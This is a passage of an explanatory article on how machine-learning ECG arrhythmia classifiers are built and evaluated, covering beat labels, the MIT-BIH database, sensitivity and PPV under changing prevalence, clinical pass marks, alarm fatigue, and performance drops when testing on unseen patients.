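# Reliability of machine-learning ECG arrhythmia classifiers in clinical use: unseen patients, pacemakers and external validation

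## How a computer labels heartbeats in an ECG

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as small changes in voltage, measured by electrodes on the skin. Doctors read it to find arrhythmias, which are heartbeats that start in the wrong place or at the wrong time, or rhythms that are too fast, too slow or irregular. An arrhythmia classifier is a program that does part of this reading. In machine learning, developers collect recordings that cardiologists have labelled, instead of writing a rule for each arrhythmia. A training procedure then adjusts the program until its labels mostly match the cardiologists' labels. Published classifiers can agree with cardiologists on 98% or 99% of beats, but agreement is often lower for new patients.

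### What the recording contains

A normal heartbeat starts as an electrical impulse in the atria, the two upper chambers, and travels down to the ventricles, the two lower chambers that pump blood out of the heart. The University of Utah's *The Standard 12 Lead ECG* defines the three marks this leaves on the tracing: the P wave is the activation of the atria, the QRS complex is the activation of the ventricles, and the T wave is the ventricles' electrical recovery. The QRS complex is usually the tallest and steepest of the three and normally lasts about a tenth of a second or a little less. The top of its upward spike is the R peak. The time from one R peak to the next is the RR interval, which is 0.8 seconds at 75 beats a minute.

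The shape and timing of a heartbeat help distinguish different arrhythmias. A beat that starts in a ventricle spreads slowly through the muscle, so its QRS complex is wide and oddly shaped. A beat that starts too early in the atria still takes the normal route through the ventricles, so its QRS complex usually looks normal. Only its early arrival and perhaps an unusual P wave distinguish it. In atrial fibrillation, the atria fire so fast that no real P waves appear, and the ventricles respond at irregular intervals. The medical reference work StatPearls (2026) identifies this combination as the hallmark of the condition.

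A lead is the voltage between two points on the body, or between one point and an average of several. Lead I runs from the right arm to the left arm, and lead II runs from the right arm to the left leg. Each lead views the heart from one direction, so the same beat can be tall in one lead and nearly flat in another. The standard hospital ECG derives twelve leads from ten electrodes. Chen, Huang and Hou (2026), in *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases*, point out that these leads are projections of one electrical source, not independent signals.

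A hospital ECG lasts ten seconds, or about a dozen beats, so it can easily miss an arrhythmia that comes and goes. A Holter monitor is a portable recorder with wired electrodes that a patient wears for a day or more. The *2025 Japanese Heart Rhythm Society / Japanese Circulation Society Consensus Statement* (Ikeda, Ashihara and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual version as having two or three leads, though some models record twelve. A patch recorder sticks to the chest without wires, and most of the Japanese models the statement lists record one channel for between a day and two weeks. A smartwatch records an ECG only when the wearer touches it with the other hand. This produces a 30- to 40-second strip of lead I, according to *Do We Still Need Conventional Holter ECGs* (Stump, Brügger and Badertscher, 2026).

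At 75 beats a minute, one day of Holter recording contains 108,000 beats. Nobody wants to check those by hand.

### One classifier, step by step

A classifier that labels single beats from a Holter recording first filters the raw signal, which drifts as the patient breathes and moves and contains muscle noise and mains hum. The filter removes the frequencies where most of this interference lies. But the heart's signal shares some of those frequencies, so a heavy filter also flattens the P wave or rounds off the QRS complex, and later steps cannot restore their original shapes.

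The computer then resamples the recording to the rate the classifier was trained on. A digital ECG is a list of voltages taken at a fixed rate, which varies between recorders. The patches that Ikeda and colleagues list take between 125 and 256 samples a second (Hz), while many hospital machines take 500. Most classifiers measure time in samples, not seconds, so skipping the conversion distorts the width of each beat. For example, if a classifier trained at 257 Hz is given a 360 Hz recording, a normal QRS complex of 100 milliseconds covers 36 samples, which at 257 Hz would be 140 milliseconds, the width of a ventricular beat.

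The program must then find each QRS complex. Chen and colleagues name the Pan–Tompkins algorithm as a common choice; it emphasises steep slopes in the signal and marks a beat where they exceed a threshold. Every later step depends on these marks. If the detector misses a beat, that beat gets no label, and two intervals of 0.8 seconds become one of 1.6 seconds, which looks like a pause. If it marks a tall T wave by mistake, it splits one interval into two short ones, and the false beat looks premature. The MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, a set of Holter recordings from Boston that many researchers use for testing, supplies R-peak positions along with its labels. The experiments in *Real-Time Heartbeat Classification on Distributed Edge Devices* take their RR intervals from those positions, so their scores don't include the mistakes a detector would make on a patient's recording.

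The program cuts out a window around each R peak. One method that Chen and colleagues describe starts the window 0.25 seconds before the peak and ends it 0.44 seconds after, then converts every window to the same number of samples. The 0.25 seconds before the peak is just long enough to include a normal P wave. In a patient with first-degree heart block, where the impulse takes more than 0.2 seconds to travel from the atria to the ventricles, the start of the P wave can fall outside the window.

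A window also cuts the beat off from its neighbours, and with them goes the timing that identifies an early atrial beat. Developers therefore compute RR intervals separately. With *R*(*i*) as the position of the *i*-th R peak, the interval is

RR(*i*) = *R*(*i* + 1) − *R*(*i*).

*Real-Time Heartbeat Classification on Distributed Edge Devices* computes nine features from the intervals between heartbeats. They include the current, previous and next intervals, and the ratios of these intervals to one another and to the patient's average over 42 beats. If a beat arrives 0.5 seconds after the last one in a patient whose average interval is 0.8 seconds, the ratio is about 0.6, which suggests that the beat is premature. This method doesn't work during atrial fibrillation, because there is no steady interval to compare the beat with. However, Chen and colleagues cite work in which adding timing features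 to a neural network improved its labelling of supraventricular ectopic beats, which include early atrial beats.

In the last step, a classifier labels the beat. Older designs pass measurements chosen by an engineer, such as QRS width, wave heights and RR ratios, to a fairly simple method like a decision tree. A convolutional neural network takes the samples in the window directly and learns during training which local patterns separate the classes. It can pick up subtler differences than the engineer thought to measure, but also traces of a particular recorder or filter if those correlate with the labels in the training data. Both designs produce a score for each class, and the beat normally gets the label with the highest score.

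Simple rules can then combine the labeled beats into rhythms. A ventricular beat after every normal one is bigeminy, and three or more ventricular beats in a row at a fast rate are ventricular tachycardia. Some labeling errors therefore matter far more than others. PhysioNet's *MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database Directory* lists 2,027 beats for recording 106 and one three-beat episode of ventricular tachycardia. A classifier that labeled the middle beat of that episode as normal, and every other beat correctly, would be 99.95% accurate on this recording but would miss its only episode of ventricular tachycardia.

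Some classifiers cut the recording into stretches of 10 or 30 seconds and label each stretch directly, instead of working up from single beats. This suits atrial fibrillation better. Stump and colleagues describe a network of this general kind. Its developers trained and validated it on 91,232 single-lead patch recordings to distinguish sinus rhythm (the normal rhythm), noise and ten arrhythmias.

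### What the labels mean

Labels come at three levels. A beat-level label applies to one heartbeat, a rhythm-level label to a stretch of the recording, and a recording-level label to the whole recording, such as the "atrial fibrillation" a watch displays for a 30-second strip. Good results at one level do not guarantee good results at another. In recording 203 of the MIT-BIH database, 2,529 of 2,980 beats are labeled "normal", but the patient is in normal sinus rhythm for less than three of the thirty minutes and in atrial fibrillation for more than twenty-one. In atrial fibrillation, most impulses still travel through the ventricles normally, so individual beats can be labeled normal even though the rhythm is abnormal.

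Most researchers sort beats into five classes from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), an American body that writes medical device standards. The table uses the grouping and counts from *A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification* (Silva, Silva and colleagues, 2025). The counts exclude the four MIT-BIH recordings with paced beats, which researchers usually leave out.

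| Class | Beat types | Beats in MIT-BIH |
|---|---|---|
| N, normal or conducted | Normal; left or right bundle branch block; atrial escape; nodal escape | 90,125 |
| S, supraventricular ectopic | Atrial premature; aberrated atrial premature; nodal premature; supraventricular premature | 2,781 |
| V, ventricular ectopic | Premature ventricular contraction; ventricular escape | 7,009 |
| F, fusion | Fusion of a ventricular and a normal beat | 803 |
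| Q, paced or unclassifiable | Paced; fusion of a paced and a normal beat; unclassifiable | 15 |

An "ectopic" beat starts outside the heart's normal starting point, and a "supraventricular" beat starts above the ventricles. An escape beat is a late beat that starts at a backup site when the expected impulse fails to arrive. A fusion beat occurs when two impulses meet in the ventricles.

Class N includes some abnormal heartbeats, such as those in bundle branch block, where one of the ventricles' two main conducting pathways fails and the QRS complex becomes wide. In recording 109, 2,492 of the 2,532 beats are of this kind, and all of them count as N. A classifier that relies on QRS width alone will confuse them with class V.

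AAMI also sets out how to test such algorithms and report their performance, currently in *Testing and reporting performance results of cardiac rhythm and ST segment measurement* (2012), which it reaffirmed in 2020. In an earlier edition, AAMI asked for beat-by-beat comparison of single ectopic beats and run-by-run comparison of consecutive ones. Run-by-run comparison would expose the lost tachycardia in recording 106.

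### The public databases

The MIT-BIH database holds 48 half-hour, two-lead recordings from 47 people, sampled at 360 Hz. They are excerpts from about 4,000 day-long Holter recordings that Boston's Beth Israel Hospital made between 1975 and 1979, about 60% of them from inpatients (Moody and Mark, 2005, *MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database*). The compilers chose 23 excerpts at random and the other 25 to include uncommon but clinically important arrhythmias.

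A simple detector first marked every beat as normal, according to the printed directory that opens with Mark and Olson's *Foreword* (1980). Two cardiologists then independently corrected the labels for each recording on 150-foot paper charts and settled their disagreements by consensus. This produced about 110,000 beat labels, along with rhythm labels.

The MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database became the usual benchmark partly because it came first. No standard test recordings for arrhythmia detectors were generally available before 1980, and by 1988 nearly a hundred research groups were using this set. All of it has been free online since 2005. According to Silva and colleagues, it is the only database recommended by AAMI that contains all five classes. Researchers also keep using it so they can compare their results with earlier ones. But it covers only 47 people, and nearly all the recordings were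 made on one model of 1970s tape recorder.

Four other collections recur in this field:

- INCART, from St Petersburg, has 75 half-hour 12-lead recordings at 257 Hz and over 175,000 beat labels. PhysioNet's *St.-Petersburg Institute of Cardiological Technics 12-lead Arrhythmia Database* notes that none of the patients had a pacemaker.
- PTB-XL is a large public collection of ten-second clinical 12-lead ECGs.
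- CPSC 2018 is the set of short 12-lead recordings from the 2018 China Physiological Signal Challenge, a contest in automatic ECG classification.
- MIMIC-IV-ECG holds some 800,000 ten-second 12-lead ECGs from the successor of the Boston hospital that supplied MIT-BIH.

The last three have no beat-level labels, so they cannot directly test a classifier of single beats.

### Measuring performance

Suppose a classifier has to find class V beats in a recording of 1,000 beats, of which 100 are V and 900 are normal.

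| | Labelled V | Labelled normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly V | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Truly normal | 30 | 870 | 900 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier finds: 60 of 100, or 60%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone: 870 of 900, or 96.7%. That may look comfortable, but over 100,000 normal beats, roughly a day of Holter recording, it means more than 3,000 false alarms. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive findings that are correct, here 60 of 90, or 66.7%. F1 combines sensitivity and PPV into one number that is high only if both are:

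F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity) = 0.63.

All of these measures depend on a threshold, the score above which the classifier labels a beat V. Lowering the threshold finds more V beats but also causes more false alarms. Plotting sensitivity against the false positive rate (one minus specificity) at every possible threshold gives a curve, and the AUC is the area under it. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen V beat gets a higher score than a randomly chosen beat of another type, with ties counting half. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. A doctor uses the classifier at only one threshold, which can be a poor choice even when the AUC is high.

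Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is 930 of 1,000 in the example, or 93%. A program that labelled every beat normal would be 90% accurate without detecting any abnormal beats. In the MIT-BIH counts above, N makes up 90,125 of 100,733 beats, so a program that labelled every beat N would be 89.5% accurate. One that missed every S beat but labelled all other classes perfectly would be 97.2% accurate. This is why Silva and colleagues put sensitivity, PPV and the false positive rate ahead of accuracy, and why these measures need to be reported separately for each class.

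PPV can also mislead, because it changes with how common the arrhythmia is. If only 10 of the example's 1,000 beats were V, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the classifier would find 6 of them and raise 33 false alarms, and PPV would drop from 66.7% to 15%. Moody and Mark caution that pooled MIT-BIH results do not estimate how common arrhythmias are in a general clinical population, because the compilers picked more than half of the recordings for their unusual content. A PPV from that database is therefore a poor guide to the PPV in a clinic.

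## Setting the intended use and the pass marks

An assessor's first job is to write down the intended use: which patients the classifier is for, which recorder and leads supply the ECG, which finding it reports, who acts on that finding, and how quickly. This statement helps determine which legal rules apply. It also determines which recordings to collect for testing and how many mistakes of each kind are tolerable.

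The Apple Watch ECG app has a usefully narrow statement of intended use. Innolitics reproduces the summary of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decision that let Apple sell the app in 2018. The app records one channel similar to lead I and tells atrial fibrillation from sinus rhythm "on a classifiable waveform". It is for people aged 22 or over, Apple does not recommend it for people with other known arrhythmias, and users should not act on a result without consulting a professional. Apple's clinical study also excluded people with pacemakers, whom the statement doesn't mention. An assessor should compare the study's exclusions with the statement's, because the study provides no evidence about people it excluded but the statement allows to use the app.

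### One network, three jobs

Suppose the same network could run on a watch, in a Holter laboratory or at a hospital bedside.

On a watch, the wearer acts on the result, usually within days or weeks. A missed arrhythmia may reassure someone who ought to see a doctor, and so delay the drugs that reduce the risk of stroke. A false alarm sends a healthy person for tests. The FDA's summary contains a short hazard analysis for this kind of software:

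| Risk | Required response |
|---|---|
| A poor signal hides an arrhythmia | Clinical testing, usability testing, labelling |
| The user misreads or over-relies on the result, then ignores acute symptoms or changes treatment | Usability testing, labelling |
| A false negative delays evaluation or treatment | Clinical testing, software checks and hazard analysis, testing on already labelled recordings |
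| A false positive leads to unnecessary procedures | As for a false negative, plus labelling |

Better accuracy would not remove the risk of over-reliance. Apple tested for this risk in a related product, a feature that notifies wearers of an irregular pulse. According to Innolitics' *Irregular Rhythm Notification Feature*, 36 of 37 participants indicated that not getting a notification would not affect their medical decisions. This is only mild evidence that wearers would not over-rely on the feature, because participants answered in a simulated home and not while feeling ill.

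In a Holter laboratory, the network picks out stretches of the recording for a technician to check. *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)* describes a screening trial that works this way. A network proposes findings from a patch recording, and trained technicians review and classify them before a report goes to the trial team. A false alarm takes a little of the technician's time, but a miss is more serious because the technician may never look at the stretch that the network failed to flag. It therefore makes sense to set the threshold low.

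At the bedside, a nurse has to respond within seconds, and a missed ventricular fibrillation can kill the patient. False alarms are dangerous too. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from 77 intensive care beds in San Francisco for 31 days. They counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day, and judged 88.8% of 12,671 arrhythmia alarms to be false. They also describe a patient's death at another hospital, where the monitor gave several low heart rate alarms before the cardiac arrest and nobody on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. In *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units*, a survey from São Paulo, 28 of 33 nurses and 41 of 59 nursing technicians reported that frequent false alarms reduce attention or response.

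A correct alarm can also be useless. Drew and colleagues set aside one patient whose implanted device ended each episode of ventricular tachycardia. Of the other 168 true ventricular tachycardia alarms, only 12 were for episodes that lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment. "Detects ventricular tachycardia" is therefore too vague for an intended use, which needs to include a minimum duration and rate.

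### What to count

The result can depend heavily on the unit of counting. Apple's notification feature reads the pulse optically instead of recording an ECG, but it illustrates the problem well. The watch takes one-minute readings and notifies the wearer when five of six in a row are irregular within 48 hours. Apple gave ECG patches to people who had already received a notification, and 226 of them supplied usable data over about a week:

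- Of the irregular one-minute readings, 66.6% coincided with atrial fibrillation.
- Of the 57 people who got another notification while wearing the patch, 78.9% were in atrial fibrillation at the time.
- Of all 226 people, 41.6% had atrial fibrillation at some point during the week.

The first figure did not meet its pass mark. The second is closer to what a wearer experiences, because the watch never shows single readings. The third matters most to a doctor who sees the patient a week later, though it isn't quite an error rate, since atrial fibrillation comes and goes. According to the study report that the FDA (2018) released, Apple had chosen the single reading as its main measure and had set no pass mark for notifications. The FDA accepted the feature anyway, citing the other results as supportive. Choosing the right unit beforehand would have avoided this problem.

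Counting by alarm also gives some patients far more weight than others. In the San Francisco study, one patient with small QRS complexes produced 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms (45%), so the overall false alarm rate partly reflects that patient's alarms.

Counting by patient has the opposite weakness. *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* (Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues, 2025) tested a network called DeepRhythmAI on recordings that lasted two weeks on average. The study counted a miss only if the network missed every episode of an arrhythmia in the recording. By that rule, a classifier that finds one of a patient's twenty episodes has made no mistake, although its sensitivity by episode is 5%. This is reasonable if the doctor only wants to know whether the patient has the arrhythmia, but it would be a very poor way to judge a bedside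 alarm.

Even a low false positive rate per beat means thousands of false alarms a day. One remedy is to raise an alarm only after several abnormal beats in a row. For a wearable system with a false positive rate of 4.7%, *From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight* estimates that requiring five consecutive abnormal beats would remove about 90% of the false alarms, which still leaves several hundred a day.

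The best unit for scoring a classifier is usually the one that somebody acts on. For a bedside alarm, sensitivity is measured by episode and false alarms by patient-day. For screening, results are counted by patient. Beat-level scores are still useful for finding out why a classifier fails, and when the classifier is used to count a patient's ectopic beats.

### How prevalence changes the PPV

Suppose *N* people use a classifier, and a share *p* of them have the arrhythmia. With sensitivity Se, it correctly flags *N* × *p* × Se people. With specificity Sp, it wrongly flags *N* × (1 − *p*) × (1 − Sp). The PPV is the first number divided by the sum of both, and *N* cancels out:

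PPV = Se × *p* / (Se × *p* + (1 − Sp) × (1 − *p*)).

This is how the PPV changes for 100,000 people when sensitivity and specificity are both 98%:

| Prevalence | People with the arrhythmia | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20,000 | 19,600 | 1,600 | 92% |
| 2% | 2,000 | 1,960 | 1,960 | 50% |
| 0.7% | 700 | 686 | 1,986 | 26% |

Exactly 50% of the people flagged have the arrhythmia. At 2% prevalence, there are 49 people without the arrhythmia for each person with it, but the classifier is 49 times as likely to flag someone who has it (98% against 2%), so true and false positives are equal in number.

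The bottom row is close to a real case. For ventricular tachycardia lasting at least ten seconds, Johnson and colleagues report a sensitivity of 98.0%, a specificity of 98.2% and a PPV of 27.2%. These figures imply a prevalence of about 0.7%. Nearly three in four positive findings were wrong, which may be acceptable if a doctor checks each one, but not if the finding triggers treatment.

Rare arrhythmias also inflate the negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are correct. At 0.7% prevalence, a program that never reported ventricular tachycardia would score 99.3%. The human technicians in the same study scored 99.7% while missing more than a third of the patients with the arrhythmia. A high negative predictive value is therefore weak evidence of safety unless sensitivity is also high.

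Developers often enrich test sets with arrhythmias because measuring sensitivity would otherwise require far more recordings. About half the people in Apple's ECG study were in atrial fibrillation, and 236 of the app's 241 atrial fibrillation results were correct, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 98%. If 1% of users had atrial fibrillation, the same sensitivity (98.3%) and specificity (99.6%) would give a PPV of about 71%. Assessors should always recalculate the PPV for the prevalence expected in the clinic.

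But the formula corrects only the proportions, not the kinds of patient. In Apple's atrial fibrillation group, 93% had the persistent or permanent form, and 87.5% of the comparison group had no history of rhythm abnormalities. Few people had frequent early beats, which also make the pulse irregular, and specificity could well be lower among those who do. A sensible plan is to measure sensitivity on an enriched set and false alarms on consecutive, unselected recordings from the intended patients.

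### Fixing the pass marks before the test

If developers choose the marks after seeing the results, they can choose ones that the classifier meets. The best-known marks set in advance are for defibrillators, which must decide whether a rhythm needs a shock. The American Heart Association (AHA) published them in 1997. Lim, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel*, list the goals and minimum numbers of cases, and a Philips defibrillator manual gives the lower confidence limits:

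| Rhythm | Minimum cases | Goal | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse ventricular fibrillation | 200 | Sensitivity above 90% | 87% |
| Rapid ventricular tachycardia | 50 | Sensitivity above 75% | 67% |
| Sinus rhythm | 100 | Specificity above 99% | 97% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 100 | Specificity above 95% | 92% |
| Other rhythms that need no shock | 30 | Specificity above 95% | 88% |

The strictest pass mark is for sinus rhythm, where a shock could only do harm. These marks suit defibrillators and shouldn't be applied to other uses. *A Reliable Method for Rhythm Analysis during Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* uses data from one set of cardiac arrests in which 43% of patients had ventricular fibrillation. At that prevalence, 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity give a PPV of 93%, but at 0.7% prevalence the PPV falls to 11%.

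The lower confidence limit is roughly the worst true performance still compatible with the results. Applying the pass mark to this limit prevents a classifier from passing because of a few lucky cases. In a defibrillator manual, Zoll reports a test with 42 correct answers out of 42, for which the lower limit is only 93.1%. For an arrhythmia classifier, each arrhythmia in the intended use needs its own lower limit for sensitivity.

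The plan must also cover recordings that produce no answer. Apple set its pass marks at 90% sensitivity and 92% specificity, and the app passed both, with lower limits of 95.8% and 97.7%. But its 98.3% sensitivity, based on 236 of 240 people, excludes 37 others in atrial fibrillation whose recordings the app called unreadable or could not classify. Including them lowers the sensitivity to 85.2% (236 of 277). Lim and colleagues are stricter and count an undecided result as "no shock", which is an error if the patient needed a shock. They also chose their threshold before looking at any test results.

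The pass mark for false alarms should be a maximum number per patient-day, based on how many the staff can handle. The San Francisco figures come to about 5.5 false alarms per occupied bed per day, from only six kinds of arrhythmia alarm. If a unit would accept one per day, a classifier that raised an alarm on single beats would need a specificity above 99.999%, assuming 108,000 beats a day. Bedside monitors make the limit easier to meet by waiting for a run of beats, and those in San Francisco waited for six before announcing ventricular tachycardia. The plan should limit alarms for the worst-affected patients as well as the average, because one San Francisco patient in persistent atrial fibrillation set off 211 alarms an hour over a six-day stay.

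Some pass marks must be set separately, because a good average can hide a failure. *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system* reports an overall specificity of at least 99.3% for a defibrillator. But during chest compressions, the first step of its analysis had a specificity of only 86.5% for asystole, against a goal of 95%. Lim and colleagues explain that the device pauses compressions and checks again before advising a shock, so an error in the first step usually just interrupts compressions. Such a low specificity would be far more dangerous without the second check.

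Patients with wide QRS complexes also need their own pass marks. Drew and colleagues found bundle branch block in 8.9% of their patients and ventricular pacing in 10.4%, and both caused false alarms. The usual beat-level benchmark won't reveal the problem with pacing because, as Silva and colleagues note, AAMI recommends leaving out patients with pacemakers. If a subgroup is too small to judge, the result should be "not shown" rather than a pass. Lim and colleagues had only nine patients with asystole, so they reported the figures for that group but gave no verdict.

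### Choosing a comparator

The reference standard supplies the correct answers. A comparator is the current method, or a possible alternative to the classifier, scored against the same answers.

A technician is the natural comparator for Holter work, but a classifier can miss many arrhythmias and still beat a technician who misses more. In the DeepRhythmAI study, the cardiologists saw only episodes that the network or a technician had flagged, so an arrhythmia that both missed was not counted as an error for either.

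Existing software can be an even lower standard. If a new algorithm halved the false alarms in San Francisco and kept every true one, 80% of its alarms would still be false. Total alarm counts can also mislead. In *Performance and safety of a novel, cable-free, patch-based, and AI-enhanced ECG monitoring*, the new system raised 364 correct high-priority alarms and the existing one raised 12. But 361 of the 364 were for extreme sinus tachycardia, a very fast but otherwise normal rhythm. For ventricular tachycardia, each system raised three correct alarms, though the existing one also raised six false ones.

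Cardiologists set a higher standard, but in studies they usually read short, selected strips. Matching them there doesn't show that a classifier can find a brief arrhythmia in two weeks of recording. Their readings are still very useful for separating the classifier's faults from the recorder's. Apple had cardiologists read the watch strips and compared their answers with hospital ECGs taken at the same time. Of the people in atrial fibrillation whose strips they assessed, the cardiologists identified 243 and called 24 strips unreadable, a detection rate of 91%. The app detected 85.2%, so a better algorithm on the same watch might have gained only a few points.

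## Testing on patients the classifier has never seen

In a clinic, nearly every patient is new to the classifier. Many published tests do not reproduce this, because they use an intra-patient split. Researchers pool all the heartbeats in a database, train on most of them and test on the rest, so beats from the same person appear in both sets. An inter-patient split puts all of a person's recordings in either the training set or the test set. For class S, switching from an intra-patient to an inter-patient split can cut a classifier's sensitivity from 90% to below 10%.

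### Why hearts differ

The heart's electrical axis is the main direction in which activation spreads through the ventricles. In healthy adults it ranges from about −30° to +90°. Lead II measures the heart's activity along +60°, so a healthy person whose axis is +60° has a tall QRS complex in that lead, while a healthy person at −30° has one that goes up about as far as it goes down. Body build accounts for part of the difference, because the heart tends to lie flatter in a heavy person and more upright in a tall, thin one. Fat also weakens the signal before it reaches the skin.

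Disease and drugs add to the variety. Scar tissue from a heart attack does not conduct, so the wave goes around it, and the QRS complex may lose height or gain a notch. Quinidine, procainamide and disopyramide, older drugs for arrhythmias, slow the wave and can widen the complex. PhysioNet's *Records in the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database* lists each patient's drugs. Fifteen of the 48 recordings come from people on one of these three, and 26 from people on digoxin, which makes the line after the QRS complex sag. Doctors prescribe all four drugs much less today.

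Even one person's normal beats can have two shapes. The 32-year-old woman in recording 212 develops right bundle branch block whenever her heart rate rises above about 90. The man in recording 230 has an extra pathway that sometimes lets the impulse reach his ventricles early, which slurs the start of the QRS complex. This happens 103 times in half an hour, and all 2,255 of his conducted beats are labeled "normal".

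Bundle branch block can make one person's ordinary beats look like another's ventricular beats. When the left bundle fails, the impulse reaches the left ventricle late, through the muscle of the right ventricle. An ectopic beat that starts in the right ventricle takes much the same route. A cardiologist can usually tell the two apart by looking at the rest of the strip, because if nearly all of a patient's beats are wide, a wide beat is normal for that patient. A classifier that is given only one window at a time cannot make this comparison.

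Class S is even harder to classify. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepArrhythmia*, point out that V beats can also arrive early, and that both kinds can be followed by a pause. The classifier therefore needs the patient's usual beat shape as well as their usual rhythm. An interval of 0.55 seconds is unremarkable in recording 213, where the normal rhythm runs at 101 to 113 beats a minute, but a beat that soon after the last would be very early in recording 123, where the rate is 41 to 65. Some S beats also reach part of the conduction system while it is still recovering, so they travel abnormally and look wide on the ECG. Recording 201 has 97 of these "aberrated" beats, which are easy to mistake for class V.

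### How a classifier can recognise the patient

An intra-patient split removes most of these difficulties, because the classifier has already learned what is normal for each patient in the test set. *Improving ECG Classification Interpretability using Saliency Maps* (2022) notes that two normal beats from the same patient will probably look very similar. If a developer randomly assigns 80% of beats to training, 96% of test beats will have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set.

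Illarionov and Khudorozhkov (2018), in *Not quite unreasonable effectiveness of machine learning algorithms*, showed how much a network can learn about the people in its training data. They cut a public atrial fibrillation database, with about ten hours of ECG from each of 23 patients, into some 52,000 pieces of 16 seconds and divided the pieces at random. Their network separated atrial fibrillation from other rhythms with an F1 of 0.988. They then trained a second classifier to identify the patient from only the 40 numbers that the network computes for each piece just before its last two layers, and it was right 95% of the time.

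A patient's identity often predicts the label. One patient had 2,301 pieces in atrial fibrillation and none in any other rhythm, while another had 13 in atrial fibrillation and 2,282 in other rhythms. For the five patients whose counts Illarionov and Khudorozhkov list, a program that identified the patient and always output that patient's more common label would be right 81% of the time. The network could have used this shortcut, but the experiment doesn't prove that it did.

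A similar shortcut is possible in the MIT-BIH database. Recording 232, from one woman, contains 1,382 supraventricular (S) beats, half of all the S beats in the database, and only 398 other beats. A program that recognised this woman and labelled all her beats, and only her beats, as S would have a sensitivity of 50% and a PPV of 78% for class S across the database without having learned anything about supraventricular beats.

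### The same model under both splits

The cleanest evidence comes from testing the same model on heartbeats from patients in its training data (an intra-patient split) and on patients it has never seen (an inter-patient split). Li and colleagues did this with a convolutional network from 2017. *ECG Heartbeat classification using deep transfer learning with Convolutional Neural Network* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt a network that Kachuee and colleagues had published in 2018 with only intra-patient results. Silva and colleagues' review lists two more models with scores for both splits. *Arrhythmia detection in inter-patient ECG signals using entropy rate features* (2024) adds a network that also receives four measurements of beat timing.

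| Model | Measure | Intra-patient | Inter-patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 network, tested by Li and colleagues | Sensitivity, class S | 90.0% | 9.7% |
| | Sensitivity, class F | 87.5% | 0.5% |
| 2018 network, rebuilt by Cao and colleagues | Accuracy | 93.1% | 81.2% |
| | Sensitivity, class S | 82.6% | 0.0% |
| | Sensitivity, class V | 82.3% | 92.4% |
| | PPV, class V | 96.6% | 30.9% |
| Convolutional network in the review by Silva and colleagues | Accuracy | 99.48% | 88.34% |
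| | PPV | 98.83% | 48.25% |
| Spiking network in the same review | Accuracy | 98.26% | 92.07% |
| Network with timing and entropy features | Accuracy | 99.1–99.2% | 97.91% |

Performance on class F collapses because two recordings, 208 and 213, hold 735 of the database's 803 F beats. A random split puts beats from both patients into training. The usual inter-patient split trains on one patient, a 23-year-old woman, and tests on the other, a 61-year-old man, and her fusion beats are little help in classifying his. According to PhysioNet, the man's fusion beats range from almost normal to almost identical to his ventricular beats.

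More surprisingly, the 2018 network's sensitivity for V beats rose on new patients. But its PPV was 30.9%, because it also labelled about 6,700 other beats as V. This would be expected if a network learns what abnormal beats look like in its training patients and is then tested on people whose normal beats have a different shape.

Cao and colleagues' comparison somewhat overstates the effect of leakage. Their intra-patient training set had 87,756 beats, including 2,223 of class S, while the inter-patient set had 51,021, including 944 of class S. Some of the drop could come from having fewer training examples. A fairer experiment would keep the number of training beats in each class the same under both splits.

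The small drop in the last row of the table may be good news, since timing measurements matter most for detecting class S. But in the usual inter-patient test set, a model can miss more than half of the S beats and still reach 97.9% accuracy. Two of the models in the table are less accurate than a program that labelled every beat N, which would score 89%. Cao and colleagues' own network reached 90.8% accuracy but found only 9% of S beats.

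Newer designs have performed only modestly better. Li and colleagues tested a range of models on new MIT-BIH patients and averaged the F1 scores for N, S, V and F, which gives the rare classes the same weight as N. Labelling every beat N scores about 0.24. Six neural networks scored between 0.36 and 0.44, while an older method, a support vector machine using measured intervals and wave shapes, scored 0.52. The general-purpose AI models Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.41 and 0.35, even though the researchers gave them beat positions and measurements. The group's own system, in which a language model calls separate measuring tools, scored highest at 0.59. Without the tool that measures intervals and wave shapes, it scored 0.35. The full system was 95% accurate, but that figure again doesn't reflect most of its weakness on the rare classes.

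Intra-patient testing is still widespread. Silva and colleagues examined 122 papers from 2017 to 2024, most of which they chose for their citation counts:

- 96 papers (79%) used the MIT-BIH database.
- 68 (56%) followed the AAMI recommendations.
- 37 (30%) used an inter-patient split.

AAMI does not specify how to divide patients between training and testing. By the review's count, at least 31 papers followed AAMI's recommendations without splitting by patient, so an assessor can infer little about leakage from the label "AAMI-compliant". The review's figure of 37 papers that did split by patient may be slightly too low, because it places the network trained on 91,232 patch recordings among those that did not, although it describes that network's 328 test recordings as an independent set. Still, the papers that did not split by patient were more influential in most years, and newcomers are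 likely to copy them.

### The standard split, DS1 and DS2

Most inter-patient results on MIT-BIH use the split that de Chazal, O'Dwyer and Reilly described in *Automatic classification of heartbeats using ECG morphology and heartbeat interval features* (2004). They left out the four recordings with paced beats and divided the other 44 into two sets of 22. According to Silva and colleagues, de Chazal's team first separated the odd- and even-numbered recordings, then swapped some to balance the classes.

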